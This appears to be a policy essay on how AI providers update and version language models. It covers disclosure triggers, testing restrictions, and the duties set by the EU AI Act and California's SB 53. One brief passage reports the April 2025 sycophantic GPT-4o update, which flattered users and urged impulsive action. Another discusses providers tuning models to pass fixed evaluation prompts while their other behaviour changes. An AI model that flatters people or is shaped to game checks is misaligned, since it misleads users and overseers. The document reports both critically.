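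Anthropic comes closest to publishing evaluation results that describe the exact model it released. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier refers to fixed weights. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means those figures do not describe the released model alone.

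Even if the names matched perfectly, a customer would have no independent way to check that the model named in an API response is the one that produced it, because the provider supplies the name. The detection methods described earlier can reveal some substitutions but cannot prove that none has occurred.

The hosting company Replicate offers a partial remedy. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file or package. Changing even one character produces a different hash. An evaluator can record the hash with the test results and use it later to call a bit-for-bit identical package. Older versions remain available under their own hashes.

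If OpenAI or Anthropic printed such a hash in each safety report and returned it with every answer, customers could compare the two in seconds. The company would not have to reveal the weights, since nobody can reconstruct them from the hash. But customers would have to trust the company to report the hash correctly, because they can't see the files on its servers and recompute it. The hash also covers only what is in the package, so a router or classifier outside the package could change without affecting it. Publishing hashes would mainly prevent accidental confusion about versions, which is the problem with GPT-5's card. Ruling out deliberate substitution would take something like the certified hardware that Cai and colleagues evaluated.

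### Terms of service that restrict testing

Providers' contracts may discourage outsiders from checking models for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

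The count of six out of nine probably overstates how much testing the contracts prevent. A clause against building a rival product does not obviously forbid a university from measuring how often a model refuses questions, and researchers have published many such tests of OpenAI's models. Other AI companies face a greater risk than universities do. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Still, vague wording may well lead a researcher without a legal department to choose a different project.

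OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature, so users lose two of the cheapest ways to detect a small change in the model.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testing in good faith. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The idea is sound, but testers should notify the provider after the test, because a provider that knows who is testing could give that account special treatment. A non-commercial rule would also exclude consultancies and software companies, which are often the first to notice a regression.

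### When a change should trigger disclosure

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing them with three measurable triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
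| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 might not have set off the capability trigger, because flattery is neither a refusal nor a dangerous ability in the usual sense. It would probably have set off the drift trigger, but that would only have required OpenAI to update its documentation. A provider could therefore comply fully and still release a model that urges people to act on impulse.

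The component trigger would have been more useful during Anthropic's faults of August 2025. The load-balancing change of 29 August affected routing, so Anthropic might have had to disclose it while complaints were increasing, and users and engineers could then have compared the dates. But the faults on Google's chips came from a server configuration and a compiler, and neither is on the list of components. Any such list will have gaps, which is a reason to define the trigger as any change to the path between request and answer that could alter the output.

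Providers could also tune their models to the tests. If a regulator measures drift on 1,000 known prompts, a provider can train each new version to answer those prompts as before while its other behaviour changes. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, though neither measure would remove the incentive to tune to the tests.

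A provider could also avoid a disclosure threshold by splitting a large change into small updates. If disclosure starts at a change of five points, it could release four updates of three points each and move the model by twelve without reporting any of them. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, rather than the version just before it, would prevent this.

The researchers call their thresholds illustrative and do not settle what they should be. That choice will largely determine the burden of re-evaluation. A low threshold leads to frequent re-evaluations, some of them caused by noise, while a high one misses changes that matter a great deal to a few customers. The triggers also suit hosted APIs better than open weights, which other companies can modify after release.

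### The case against announcing everything

The main drawback of fuller disclosure is that people stop reading. A doctor treating an emergency patient, for example, will not read release notes, however good they are. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that disclosing every change would overload users and disrupt their work. They use the term "update opacity" for cases in which users can't tell why the same input now gives a different output. This can happen because nobody recorded the reason, users can't get at the record, or the record is too long or technical for them to use.

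Changes to models already in use are easy to miss in OpenAI's changelog. Of its 44 entries from September to November 2026, only three announced a change to the model behind an existing name, and one of those was about the image bug. The rest covered new products, prices, security settings and the like.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure, so that users are told only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, with different information for different groups. They developed the idea for settings such as medicine, but it suits language models too. A provider could keep a complete, machine-readable changelog and alert each customer only about the models that customer uses. Only two of the nine providers in the Scorecard offer a machine-readable changelog, which seems easy to fix.

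Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A detailed account of a new training method or data source could help a competitor, and customers rarely need one. They need to know that the weights changed and what got worse. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold methods, but a weak reason to withhold which part of the system changed and when. DeepSeek disclosed in July that the only change to V4-Flash was new post-training, without publishing the method.

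Announcing a change helps attackers more in some cases than in others. If a company announces that it has relaxed a biology classifier for a certain group of questions, it tells attackers where to try first. It can instead describe the effect in general terms ("fewer false alarms for school and university biology") and give details only to vetted testers. When it repairs a weakness, it can wait to announce the repair until it has reached every server. Keeping a change entirely secret offers less protection than it seems to, because a determined attacker can look for changes by sending test questions every day. It also leaves ordinary customers unsure what has changed.

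Finally, requiring advance notice could slow urgent repairs. If OpenAI had needed to wait for a review period before its emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025, the faulty update would have done more harm. For emergencies, notice within a day or two after the change is enough.

### What is in force now

Most of the relevant law comes from the EU AI Act of 2024, which applies to companies that offer models in the EU wherever they are based. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is narrower. The main dates are:

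| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models first offered from that date |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU duties |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | The main EU rules for many high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring |

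Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules but left enforcement against model providers on schedule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require changes, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

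The European Commission is likely to try technical talks with companies before fines. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes such talks as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

### When an update is a new model in EU law

EU law treats most updates as further development of the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run. Any later development by the provider, whether before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

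On this reading, DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731 is the same model as the April preview, because only the post-training was new. A version with its own large pretraining run would be a new model, whatever its name. A version made by continued pretraining seems to count as the same model, since it builds on an earlier run, but the wording is open to argument. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute over what counts as a new model, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

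A provider still has legal duties when an update counts as the same model. It must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. One set is for the EU's AI Office, which can request it, and the other is for downstream providers, companies that build the model into their own products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for downstream providers includes the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, and should help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The FAQ does not list regressions from the previous version as a separate item.

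Neither set has to be public, so a software company in the EU can ask for documentation that a researcher or a ChatGPT user has no right to see. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for showing compliance with the Act, must normally answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI Code of Practice*. This deadline could help a customer who suspects an unannounced change.

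The broad definition of a model may also delay some duties. Suppose a company first offered a model in the EU in 2024 and releases a version with new post-training in 2026. If both count as one model, the company seems to have until August 2027 to comply for the new version too. GPT-5 came out five days after the August 2025 cut-off, so its deadline could depend on whether it has an older base, which is unsettled. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to confirm which of their models are already subject to the rules and to document their reasoning.

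### Updates to the most capable models

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The total includes training after release, so an update can take a model past this threshold. If pretraining took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and each round of reinforcement learning adds 10²⁴, the third round brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

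These providers have to assess risks continuously. Companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of further training or when more users get access. They carry out a full assessment before first release and again under the conditions in the Code's Measure 7.6. The main condition is that the company has reason to believe its earlier grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. An update that only makes the model wordier would not normally require a full assessment.

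The Code also covers some changes outside the model's weights. Signatories recognise that a risk assessment should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs. Giving an old model new tools or a much larger reasoning budget could therefore call for new tests.

Signatories must attach a version number, a date and a changelog to every update of their safety framework, the document that describes how they manage these risks. The changelog must explain how and why the framework changed. Users need similar information about changes to the model itself, but the requirement applies only to the framework.

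### Customers who modify a model

A customer who fine-tunes somebody else's model can become the legal provider of the result. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Customers of closed models usually don't know how much that was. If they can't estimate it and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

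Almost no ordinary customer will come near this threshold. For example, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 30 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/185,000 of the threshold. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own modification.

The one-third test does not apply to the original provider, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. OpenAI could use half of a model's original computing power for new post-training, and the Commission would still consider it the same model. The test is meant to decide when responsibility for a model passes to another company, not when customers should be told about an update. OpenAI is responsible for its own model in any case.

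Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside a tool that ranks job applicants could qualify, even if the supplier calls the new version a drop-in upgrade. A company can prepare by describing expected model updates, and the tests each must pass, in its first assessment. The postponed deadline gives it until December 2027.

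### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU's documentation rules do. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

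The law does not define "substantially modified". The term presumably covers a version that can do much more dangerous work in biology than its predecessor, but not one that only has a slightly friendlier tone. Many updates keep the same base and improve moderately at everything, and it is much less clear whether these qualify. A cautious developer will publish a report for each named release, as the largest companies mostly do already.

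The wording less clearly covers a new system prompt or router, because the model itself stays the same. Developers also do not have to list regressions or compare the new version with the old one. If an update breaks a company's invoice parsing, a report on catastrophic risk will probably not mention the problem, even if the report meets every legal requirement.
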